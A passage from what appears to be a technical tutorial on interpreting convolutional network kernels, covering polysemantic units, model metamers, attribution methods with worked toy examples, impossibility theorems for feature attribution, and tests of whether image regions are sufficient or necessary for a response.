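A more informative method is to cluster the images by the products the kernel sums to get its response, each of which is a weight times an earlier activation. Suppose a kernel has weights of 1, 1 and 0.2 on three earlier maps, which respond to cat eyes, shiny metal and smooth edges. A cat face gives these maps the values 0.9, 0 and 0.5, so the products are 0.9, 0 and 0.1. A car front gives 0, 0.9 and 0.5, so the products are 0, 0.9 and 0.1. Both sums are 1.0, but the two lists of products have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01.

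Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, use such lists to split a polysemantic unit:

1. Collect the positions in many photographs where the unit responds most strongly.
2. Calculate the products for each position, and scale each list to length 1 so that only its pattern matters.
3. Group the lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters and decides for itself how many there are.
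4. Give each cluster its own subunit, with weights chosen so that the subunits add up exactly to the original unit before ReLU.

The earlier method *PURE* (2024) also separates a unit's features by the parts of the network that produce them, but its clustering algorithm requires the number of clusters in advance.

For matching images, the first three steps are enough. We can add the reference photograph and its matches to the collection and see which cluster each falls in. If the photograph falls in one cluster and a match in another, the kernel probably responds to different content in the two images. The photograph may also fall outside every cluster, because the clusters come from the strongest responses and the kernel may respond to the photograph only moderately.

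Bağcı and colleagues assume that different concepts reach a unit through different earlier units, but a single concept can also arrive through different units. A dog-head kernel could receive left-facing heads from one earlier kernel and right-facing heads from another. Its lists would then form two clusters, even though people would call both a dog's head. Separate clusters are therefore good evidence of separate routes, but someone still has to judge whether the routes carry unrelated features.

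### Following the response between two images

Another check is to change one matching image gradually into the other and watch the response. It matters a great deal how one makes the change. If we blend the activations of the previous layer instead of the pixels, the result is the same for every kernel. With *q<sub>A</sub>* and *q<sub>B</sub>* for those activations, and the same sum *s* before ReLU in both images,

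$$w^{\top}\big((1-t)\,q_A+t\,q_B\big)+b=(1-t)\,s+t\,s=s$$

for every *t* from 0 to 1. The response stays constant between a cat face and a car front just as it does between two views of a dog. This follows from the same geometry as the ReLU polytopes.

Fading one image into the other pixel by pixel isn't reliable either. A complex cell detects only stripes, but it stops responding halfway between two opposite phases because the stripes cancel out. A polysemantic kernel might stay active for a half-transparent cat over a half-transparent car, because the blend contains some of both features.

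The most useful path between two images consists of plausible images that differ in one named way. Olah and colleagues rotated photographs that activated a curve detector. The detector's response gradually faded, and the detector for the next orientation responded instead. For dogs' heads, they suggest rendering a 3D model from different angles. If the response stays high at every angle, this supports the idea that the kernel detects one feature with many appearances. There is no similar series of ordinary objects between a cat and a car, but failing to find a path doesn't prove that none exists.

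### How common polysemantic units are

We don't reliably know how many convolutional kernels are polysemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is that a network represents more features than it has units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) notes that regularisation or noise during training can also produce them, so even a wide layer may contain some.

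The best recent evidence is about transformers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* looks for Rosetta Neurons, which are units whose activations closely follow those of a unit in an independently trained model. Their number grew in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of all units is about 60% lower. In larger vision models, GPT-5.4 classified more of the Rosetta Neurons, and fewer of the other units, as responding to a single feature.

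This suggests that units with one clear feature become more numerous in larger models but make up a shrinking minority. However, the study didn't test convolutional kernels, and its measure depends on GPT-5.4's judgement. When GPT-5.4 had to predict which of ten new images would activate a unit, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The number of images also affected the result. GPT-5.4 received between 2 and 50 of each unit's most activating images, and it classified fewer units as having a single feature when it received more images. The share of units classified this way began to level off at around 20 images. A batch of six matching images could therefore easily make a polysemantic kernel look as if it had one feature.

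### Matching a whole layer

A model metamer has to match a reference image on every kernel in a layer. The term comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. In a network without connections that bypass the matched layer, later layers receive only that layer's output, so an exact metamer also matches the reference image in all of them. Earlier layers may still respond differently.

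An exact metamer for a layer is a matching image for every kernel in that layer. An image that matches one kernel may not match the others, so a single kernel usually has many more matching images than its layer has metamers.

This relationship can fail when the match is only approximate. Suppose a metamer has a relative error of 0.05 over a layer of 512 kernels. If one kernel accounts for an average share of the layer's squared activation, the norm of its map is 1/√512, or 4.4%, of the layer's norm. In the worst case, where the entire error falls on this kernel, its relative error would be 1.13. Anyone using a metamer to study one kernel should therefore measure the error in that kernel's map separately.

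*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used metamers to test whether networks have the same invariances as people. If they do, people should recognise a dog in every metamer of a dog photograph.

The researchers started each visual metamer from faint noise around mid-grey and ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent on ‖*A* − *A*′‖/‖*A*‖, where *A* and *A*′ are the layer's activations for the photograph and the changing image. They capped the step length at 1 and halved the cap every 3,000 steps. Noise leaves many ReLU outputs at zero, where the gradient vanishes, so they treated the derivative of the matched layer's ReLU as 1 everywhere. This could also help when searching for matches to a single map, which often has many zeros.

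A metamer had to pass two tests before anyone saw it:

- Its activations had to match those of the photograph better than would happen by chance, judging by a million random pairs of training images. It had to pass on two correlation measures and on the signal-to-noise ratio.
- The network had to put it in the same one of 16 categories as the photograph.

Requiring a match to be closer than random pairs isn't a strict test, but Feather and colleagues report that the matches were generally good, with correlations close to 1. Match quality also didn't predict how well people recognised a metamer, so loose matches are unlikely to explain the results.

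### What people could recognise

Participants saw a photograph or a metamer, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of the 16 categories. Chance accuracy was about 6%. In the first experiment, 22 people saw metamers from five standard networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They recognised metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy fell towards chance for those from the last layers. Many late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Five networks trained on more data and networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on images with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, didn't help people recognise the late metamers either.

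Adversarial training made the metamers considerably easier to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size didn't. People still recognised metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks less well than photographs. Their accuracy would also have been lower if they had needed to name the object themselves instead of choosing from 16 options.

Feather and colleagues also tested whether the search itself made the metamers hard to recognise. Different optimisation settings changed the look of the metamers somewhat, but people still recognised them poorly. A smoothness prior made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, though not as easy as those from the adversarially trained version. The strongest prior also interfered with the match. In AlexNet's first layer, only 2 of 400 metamers made with it passed the two tests. An image can therefore look more natural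 because it matches the activations less closely.

Networks that were more resistant to adversarial perturbations didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

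### Invariances peculiar to one network

If recognising objects required these invariances, other networks that recognise objects should share them. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally couldn't recognise late metamers from the standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. How well other networks recognised the metamers also predicted how well people did, with a correlation of at least 0.86 for both visual and auditory models. Many of the invariances therefore seem to be specific to one network.

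In that case, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, using an ensemble of four convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. They generated each metamer over 40,000 steps, switching networks every ten steps. The ensemble's late-layer metamers stayed recognisable, whereas those from single networks quickly became unrecognisable. Ensembles of transformers did worse. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often failed to recognise them.

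The study measured recognition with other networks, not people. An ensemble also imposes more constraints than one network, so an image that satisfies them can differ less from the photograph. Some of the improvement may come from the extra constraints rather than from useful invariances the networks share. Adding a similar number of constraints from within one network could test this.

In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) compared families of architectures. They took 80 pretrained networks from 15 families, such as VGG and ResNet, and fitted each to predict brain scans of the primary visual cortex and a later visual area, hV4, in people looking at photographs. They then made 9,000 images, each required to preserve the predictions of every model in one family.

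On their scale, an error of 0 means identical predictions, and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs. The error averaged 0.087 within the family that had produced an image and 0.413 in other families. The lower error within the same family is unsurprising because the search had optimised for it, but the differences between other families were also very consistent across sets of photographs.

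Transfer between families often worked better in one direction than in the other. In one condition, images made for VGG preserved the predictions of other families fairly well, while images made for other families preserved VGG's less well. MobileNet, a family of small networks, showed the opposite pattern. Family size may explain some of this, since the families ranged from 1 to 15 networks and a larger family imposes more constraints. Also, the images preserved predicted brain responses, which aren't the same as a layer's activations. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a match found in VGG-16 will work in another network.

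### What recognition requires and what it ignores

Recognition requires some invariance, since a classifier has to give the same answer for a dog facing left and a dog facing right. But networks may also be invariant to content that matters. Jacobsen and colleagues argued this in 2018, calling the problem "excessive invariance".

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards, from its final values to the exact image that produces them. The first 1,000 values are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remaining values of another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. The network was about as accurate as VGG-19, so it wasn't simply a poor classifier. A gradient search on ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50,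 produced similar results, although the scores matched only approximately.

A lack of training data doesn't seem to explain this. In a simpler test, a network learned to tell points on a small sphere from points on a large one with 100% accuracy. Jacobsen and colleagues could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier that used only the values the first one ignored didn't make this mistake, so the information was available but the network hadn't used it.

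"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes this invariance to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label but doesn't require it to use every feature that distinguishes the classes. If stripes are enough to identify a tiger in the training photographs, the network can ignore the tiger's shape. The paper proposes an additional loss that penalises the network when the values it ignores in classification still reveal the class.

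The dog-head unit and the ensemble metamers support the view that networks learn some invariances because recognition needs them. But for late layers of standard networks, the evidence for excessive invariance is stronger. People can't recognise the metamers from these layers, and other networks do the same task without sharing the invariances. Feather and colleagues also suggest that a system could recognise an object from any angle without discarding the angle, by representing the object and the angle separately.

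One objection is that metamers that start from noise look unlike any training image, so failing to tell noise from a dog may matter little if the network is only used on photographs. This objection applies less to Jacobsen and colleagues' images, many of which look almost natural.

### From a layer to one kernel

These findings don't apply directly to the kernel that responds to the striped ball. A layer's metamers show changes that all of its kernels tolerate together, so this kernel tolerates them too, but it may also tolerate others. The features that all the metamers share may still be there because of other kernels, so their presence doesn't show that this kernel needs them.

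Human recognition is also the wrong test for a single kernel, which may respond only to the ball's stripes. People might see no ball in an image that clearly contains those stripes, or they might recognise the ball from its outline, which such a kernel doesn't respond to.

A single kernel can also be insensitive to content that matters for recognition without being faulty. If a kernel gives the same map for an orange ball and a grey one, the network may still detect the difference, because other kernels in the layer may respond to colour. To check, one can run both images through the network and compare the layer's other 511 maps.

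## Dividing the activation among pixels and regions

Matching images show what could change in a photograph without affecting a kernel's response. Researchers usually use attribution to find out which parts of the photograph produced that response. Attribution divides the credit for an activation among pixels or regions. Most attribution methods need a single number to divide, and a map in block 4 has 784, so we must first reduce the map to one number, for example by taking the highest value over the striped ball or adding up the whole map. The toy kernel, which computes max(0, 2*g* − *r* − *b*) for one pixel, has only one value, so we can work out by hand what each method gives for the yellow pixel (0.9, 1, 0.1), where the response is 1.0.

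### From enlarged maps to relevance scores

Enlarging the feature map is the simplest approach, but it gives the yellow pixel a single value of 1.0 and doesn't divide this among the three colours.

Occlusion covers part of the image with a neutral filling, such as black or grey, and measures how far the response falls. Setting green to 0 lowers the toy kernel's response from 1.0 to 0, so green gets a credit of +1.0. Setting red to 0 raises the response to 1.9, and setting blue to 0 raises it to 1.1, so they get credits of −0.9 and −0.1. The three credits add up to 0 instead of 1.0. Removing green lowers the sum before ReLU by 2.0, but the response can't fall below zero, so occlusion captures only half of that drop. In a photograph, the filling can also make the image look unnatural. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a score may then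 drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything the network was trained on.

The toy kernel's gradient is (−1, 2, −1) for every colour that activates it. The gradient measures how sensitive the kernel is to each colour value, but doesn't divide the response of 1.0 among them. Multiplying each component by the pixel's value for that colour splits the response into −0.9 for red, +2.0 for green and −0.1 for blue.

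A gradient can also be zero for content that changed the activation a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. A kernel behaves like this if it has a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 on an earlier unit that *x* has switched off.

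LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes credit down through the network one layer at a time. Unit *j* has credit *R<sub>j</sub>* and receives *z<sub>ij</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>* from input *i*. Its basic rule gives that input

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j\qquad\text{with}\qquad z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j$$

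Each input's contribution is then the sum of the amounts it receives from all the units it feeds into. For the toy kernel, the contributions are again −0.9, +2.0 and −0.1.

The rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If a unit has a credit of 1 and its two inputs contribute +5.00 and −4.99, they get credits of +500 and −499. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to add a small constant to the denominator, but a constant of 0.1 would remove ten elevenths of this unit's credit. The other is to divide a share *α* of the credit among the positive contributions and a share *β* = 1 − *α* among the negative ones. With equal shares, the yellow pixel's credits are +0.45 for red, +0.50 for green and +0.05 for blue. These add up to 1.0, but red gets almost as much credit as green even though it lowered the response. Bach and colleagues caution that a decomposition with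 the right total is not unique and may not be meaningful.

LRP can also give different results for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two such networks, ReLU(ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub>) − 1 − ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub>)) and ReLU(ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − 1) − ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub>)). Both output 1 at *x*<sub>1</sub> = 3 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1. If the biases get no credit, LRP gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, and 2 and −1 in the second.

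### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which depend only on the function a network computes. The method starts from a baseline *x*′, such as a black image, and changes it into the photograph *x* along a straight line. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in each value:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

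The credits add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property known as completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. If the credits' total isn't close to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the sum needs more steps.

The methods so far measure different things, even where their numbers agree:

| Method | Question | Red, green, blue for the yellow pixel |
|---|---|---|
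| Enlarged feature map | Where was the kernel active? | 1.0 for the whole pixel |
| Occlusion with black | How far does the response fall without this part? | −0.9, +1.0, −0.1 |
| Gradient | How fast does the response change with a slight change here? | −1, +2, −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | What share did each input have in the sums the network computed? | −0.9, +2.0, −0.1 |
| Integrated gradients from black | How much did each value add as the whole image changed from black to the photograph? | −0.9, +2.0, −0.1 |

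The straight line from the baseline to the input is one of many possible paths. SHAP, another common method, switches features from their baseline values to their actual ones in every possible order and averages how much each changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two approaches on min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), which a ReLU network can compute as *x*<sub>1</sub> − ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) for positive inputs. With a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*<sub>1</sub>, because the minimum equals *x*<sub>1</sub> all along the line. Averaging over orders gives each input half, because the minimum stays at zero until both are switched. If a kernel needs both orange and stripes, the choice of method could determine which of them an explanation names.

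Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind with certain desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved uniqueness under four different sets of axioms, but such proofs don't determine which baseline to use.

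### How the baseline changes the credit

For the toy kernel, black and white both give a response of 0. With either as the baseline, the credits therefore add up to the full response:

| Pixel | Baseline | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (0.9, 1, 0.1) | Black | −0.9 | +2.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Yellow (0.9, 1, 0.1) | White | +0.1 | 0 | +0.9 | 1.0 |
| Dark green (0, 0.5, 0) | Black | 0 | +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
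| Dark green (0, 0.5, 0) | White | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |

The correct explanation for why the yellow pixel activates the kernel depends on the color it is compared with. Compared with black, it activates the kernel because it has so much green. Compared with white, it does so mainly because it has so little blue, and green gets no credit because white has just as much of it.

Yellow and dark green are matching pixels, but their credits differ under either baseline, so equal activations don't imply equal attributions. The total is 1.0 in every row, so we can't use it to tell which attribution is right.

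Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a response near zero and no visible signal, and they usually choose black. But the toy kernel's response is zero for every shade of grey. With a grey baseline of brightness *s*, the yellow pixel's credits are *s* − 0.9 for red, 2 − 2*s* for green and *s* − 0.1 for blue, so the choice of grey changes the credits but not their total.

A heatmap can hide this disagreement because it usually adds up the three colour credits at each pixel. The yellow pixel then gets 1.0 for any grey baseline. With larger kernels, the baseline can also change which location gets the credit. For example, the edge kernel's response is 1.2 on its patch with columns of brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. A black baseline gives the left column −0.6 and the right column +1.8, so the heatmap would highlight the bright side of the edge. A white baseline gives the left column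 +2.4 and the right column −1.2, so the heatmap would highlight the dark side.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same problem in photographs. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit because they don't differ from the baseline. If the stripes on the orange ball were completely black, they would get no credit either, even for a kernel that responds only to stripes. The heatmap would highlight the orange between them, and a reader might conclude that the colour caused the response.

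The article compares several alternative baselines. With a blurred copy of the photograph, no single colour always gets zero credit, but fine detail gets more credit than smooth areas, which hardly change when blurred. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, so one would average the credits over many noise images. This requires choosing a distribution of baselines instead of a single one.

We can also choose a baseline to compare two particular colors. To find out why yellow and dark green give the same response, we use dark green as the baseline for yellow. The credits are −0.9 for red, +1.0 for green and −0.1 for blue, which add up to 0. The yellow pixel's additional green raises the response by as much as its red and blue lower it.

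### Strong excitation offset by inhibition

The same response can come from weak excitation alone or from stronger excitation that inhibition partly cancels. Dark green excites the toy kernel by 1.0 and has no red or blue to inhibit it. Yellow excites it by 2.0 and inhibits it by 1.0, which gives the same response. A response of zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from a black pixel, which neither excites nor inhibits the kernel, or from a white pixel, which excites it by 2.0 and inhibits it by 2.0.

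Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, study images that strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. They multiply each activation *h<sub>i</sub>* in an earlier layer by the gradient of the unit's response *a* before ReLU, and add up the positive and negative products separately:

$$S_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial h_i}\qquad E^+=\sum_i\max(S_i,0)\qquad E^-=\sum_i\max(-S_i,0)$$

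A maximally tense image has high values of both *E*<sup>+</sup> and *E*<sup>−</sup>. The difference *E*<sup>+</sup> − *E*<sup>−</sup> should be close to the response. Hamblin and colleagues tested this on 20 random class scores from several networks, using all the images in ImageNet's validation set. The difference correlated almost perfectly with the response for contributions measured in most hidden layers, but much less for pixels. For the layer directly before a kernel, the difference equals the response apart from the bias, because the kernel adds up weighted activations. This makes that layer a better place than the pixels to look for cancellation.

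The main example is a unit in GoogLeNet that detects curves of one orientation. Patches of uniform colour neither excited nor inhibited it, while other images did both strongly. In some of these, a curve of the right orientation appeared in one place and an opposing curve in another, so a heatmap with separate colours for excitation and inhibition could show where each came from. In others, excitation and inhibition came from different kernels at the same place. These were harder to interpret because the heatmap highlighted the same region for both.

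Content unrelated to the feature can also cause strong excitation and inhibition. If features outnumber units, which is known as superposition, unrelated features share units and interfere. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, an input also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the excitation and inhibition largely cancelled out. The same may happen in real networks. In the deeper layers of GoogLeNet, the same images often made the largest contributions to many units, as one would expect from interference.

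A comparison of matching images should therefore include *E*<sup>+</sup> and *E*<sup>−</sup> as well as the map, because the same edit can affect the activation differently in two images with the same map. For example, removing red from the yellow pixel nearly doubles the response, but the dark green pixel has no red to remove. High values of both sums show that cancellation occurred in the network's arithmetic, but not that a person would find two opposing features in the picture.

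### The impossibility theorems

Changing a region that has no credit can still change the response, and increasing the content of a region with positive credit can lower it. An attribution is therefore not a prediction of how the response will change, although people often read it as one. The toy kernel shows both cases. With a white baseline, green gets no credit for the yellow pixel, although the kernel is more sensitive to green than to any other colour. Low red gets positive credit, but raising red lowers the response.

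Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such failures are general for methods with two properties. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the response and the average response over the baseline distribution *μ*, which may be a single image:

$$\sum_j\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the same credit as it would if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties under mild conditions on the model.

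Suppose a user wants to know how a model behaves when feature *j* moves by up to *δ* from its current value. There are two candidates, such as a response that rises with the feature and one that falls. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to choose between them. Let the specificity be the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity its lowest probability over all models with the second. The theorem states that

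$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

There are two conditions. Some of the baseline distribution must lie outside the interval around the current value, which is usually true of a black image. The class of possible models must also contain functions with either behaviour inside the interval and straight pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition.

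The proof relies on being able to change a model outside the interval. Take one feature with a current value of 0.5, a baseline of 0 and an interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Model A rises from 0.9 to 1.1 across the interval, and model B falls from 1.1 to 0.9. We extend each to the left with a straight line that reaches 0 at the baseline, which takes a slope of 2.25 for A and 2.75 for B. Both models output 1.0 at the current value and 0 at the baseline, so completeness gives the feature a credit of 1.0 in both, and we can't tell from the credit which model we have. By choosing other slopes, we could give the feature any credit in either model without changing the model inside the interval. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

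This is a worst-case result, so attributions could still be informative for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of eight datasets, three of which contained images. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and used attributions to predict whether the output would rise and whether it was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients and two related local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

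The image tests were demanding because each feature was a single pixel, which rarely has much effect on its own. The results don't show that attributions are equally uninformative about whole regions, such as the striped ball.

### Narrower questions, direct queries and other axioms

One reply is to restrict the question or the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always reveals whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, while complete and linear methods may fail even at that. But people rarely want to know about such small changes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions the model could plausibly be computing. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because its slope could change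 sharply right next to the point where the gradient was taken. They become informative if we know that the model's slopes and curvature are low. For example, if the curvature is at most *K*, a prediction from the gradient is wrong by at most *Kt*²/2 after a step of length *t*.

An explanation of a kernel's activation could include the range of pixel values over which it holds. For example, each additional 0.1 of red lowers the toy kernel's response to the yellow pixel by 0.1, for any red value, as long as green stays above 0.55 and blue stays at 0.1. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching such statements to explanations. On its card for a rejected loan applicant, the advice to save more money holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The cards are for tables of data, and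 finding a similar range for thousands of pixels would be much harder.

Another reply is to run the model on changed inputs instead of inferring its behaviour from an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues show how reliable this is for one feature. Suppose the response changes by at most *L* per unit of change in the feature, and we want to detect an effect of size *ε* within a range *δ*. A test with *n* random queries never reports an effect that isn't there, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

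$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With *L* = 2, *δ* = 1 and *ε* = 0.1, 22 queries are enough for 90%. But the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a ten-pixel watermark, and a unit in block 4 of VGG-16 has a receptive field of 8,464 pixels. Direct queries are therefore practical only for a few named changes, such as fading the ball from orange to grey.

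A third option is to change the axioms. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual ones are too restrictive. They prove that any method that is complete and linear, and gives no credit to features the model never uses, is close to gradient times input if the model is nearly linear. Their alternative keeps linearity but drops completeness. It assigns credits for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then builds the credits for any continuous model from these. In their introductory version, a feature's credit is the average response when that feature keeps its value and all the others vary.

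For the toy kernel, the average response over all colours is 0.29. Holding only green at the yellow pixel's value of 1 raises the average to 1.00, holding only blue at 0.1 raises it to 0.51, and holding only red at 0.9 lowers it to 0.11. The high green and low blue therefore favoured a response, while the high red worked against it. This description is more balanced than one based on a black or a white baseline, but it assumes that all colours are equally common, and a different assumption would change the numbers. Taimeskhanov and Garreau leave this choice to the user. The new method also shares the problem behind the impossibility theorems, because each credit depends only on responses at the feature's current value and so can't show what would happen if that value changed.

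### From model outputs to a kernel

Bilodeau and colleagues write about the outputs of whole models, but their theorem also applies to a single value in a deep kernel's map if the layers below the kernel are complex enough. The proof doesn't require the output to be a class score, and the value in the map is also a function of the pixels, computed by a ReLU network. This value can't be negative, but models A and B above don't need negative values either.

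This uncertainty doesn't apply to a kernel in the first layer, because its weights show directly how it responds to the pixels. It also doesn't apply to how a deep kernel depends on the layer before it. We can calculate exactly how much each map in that layer contributed to the kernel's response to the striped ball, and how the response would change if that map changed. The uncertainty is in the steps from the pixels to those maps.

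The theorem may not hold in the same form for a whole feature map. Extending the proof directly would require changing a kernel's behaviour at one position independently of the others, which is impossible because the kernel applies the same weights at every position. The researchers don't examine this case. The attributions of many positions together may reveal more about a kernel than the attribution of one.

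## Deciding whether the whole content or only part of it was needed

An attribution divides the credit for a kernel's response, but it doesn't show whether the response would have persisted without some of the content. Zhuang and colleagues also left this question open for their optimised images. To answer it for one photograph, we can remove content and run the network again. The answer depends on what replaces the removed content and how much we allow the map to change.

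### Definitions with a tolerance and a replacement

Let *x* be the photograph and *A* a set of its pixels. We build a test image *x<sub>A</sub>* by keeping the pixels in *A* and taking all the others from a replacement *g*, such as plain grey or a blurred copy of the photograph. The relative error of the kernel's map *F* is then

$$d(A)=\frac{\|F(x_A)-F(x)\|_2}{\|F(x)\|_2}$$

For a tolerance *ε*, such as 0.1:

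- *A* is sufficient if *d*(*A*) ≤ *ε*.
- *A* is necessary if *d*(*A<sup>c</sup>*) > *ε*, where *A<sup>c</sup>* is the rest of the photograph.

The whole photograph is always sufficient, so we usually look for a minimal sufficient part, which has no smaller sufficient part inside it. *A* is sufficient exactly when the rest of the photograph isn't necessary, because we test both with the same image. For example, if the striped ball alone preserves the map, replacing everything around it changes the map by no more than the tolerance.

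*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives similar definitions for classifiers. The replacement is an explicit function, which can be a fixed colour or another photograph. A sufficient part has to produce the original label, and can also be required to keep a chosen share of the original confidence.

The edge kernel shows why the definition should specify the replacement. Its response is 1.2 on the patch whose columns have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If we keep only the right column and make the others black, the response is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Filling them with 0.2 gives exactly 1.2, mid-grey (0.5) gives 0.3, and white gives 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, the right column is sufficient for only one of these four fills, 0.2.

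### Grey fill, blur and natural infill

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) compares four ways of removing the bird from 1,000 bird photographs. The classifier Inception-v3 named 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was replaced with grey, 8.9% when an inpainting network replaced it with plausible background, and 4.4% when it was replaced with random noise.

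A bird's outline stayed visible under blur, grey and noise fills, and only inpainting removed it. But noise gave the lowest accuracy, so accuracy reflects more than how much a fill removes. Noise probably also adds patterns that favour other classes.

Grey can have the same effect. In a photograph of a freight car, a grey square over part of the car lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out much of the background instead, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. Blur has the opposite weakness, because it obscures information without eliminating it (*IBO*, 2024). When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, the average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32.

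Natural infill suits tests of necessity, which remove an object, better than tests of sufficiency, which replace everything around it. When the inpainting network had to fill in the background around a bird, it copied feathers and beaks into the background. The copied feathers could activate a kernel that responds to feathers.

For the striped ball, the choice of fill could reverse the verdict on whether the ball was necessary:

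| Fill for the ball | Kernel that responds to orange | Kernel that responds to round outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Necessary, because the orange is gone | Not necessary, because a grey disc remains |
| Blur | Not necessary, because the orange remains | Depends on how soft the outline becomes |
| Natural infill | Necessary | Necessary |

### Two stripes that can replace each other

Even with a perfect fill, removing one part at a time can miss the cause. Suppose an image contains two identical stripes, and the response is 1 if at least one stripe is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either stripe leaves the response at 1, so occlusion gives each a score of 0. Each stripe is sufficient on its own, but neither is individually necessary. Removing both lowers the response to 0, which shows that at least one of them is necessary.

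Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, average over the orders in which the stripes could appear. Whichever stripe comes first raises the response from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5. This is more informative than two zeros, but kernels that combine the stripes in other ways get the same values:

| Response | With one stripe | Is one stripe sufficient? | Is each stripe necessary? | Occlusion scores | Shapley values |
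|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | 1 | Yes | No | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (*a* + *b*)/2 | 0.5 | No | Yes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| min(*a*, *b*) | 0 | No | Yes | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

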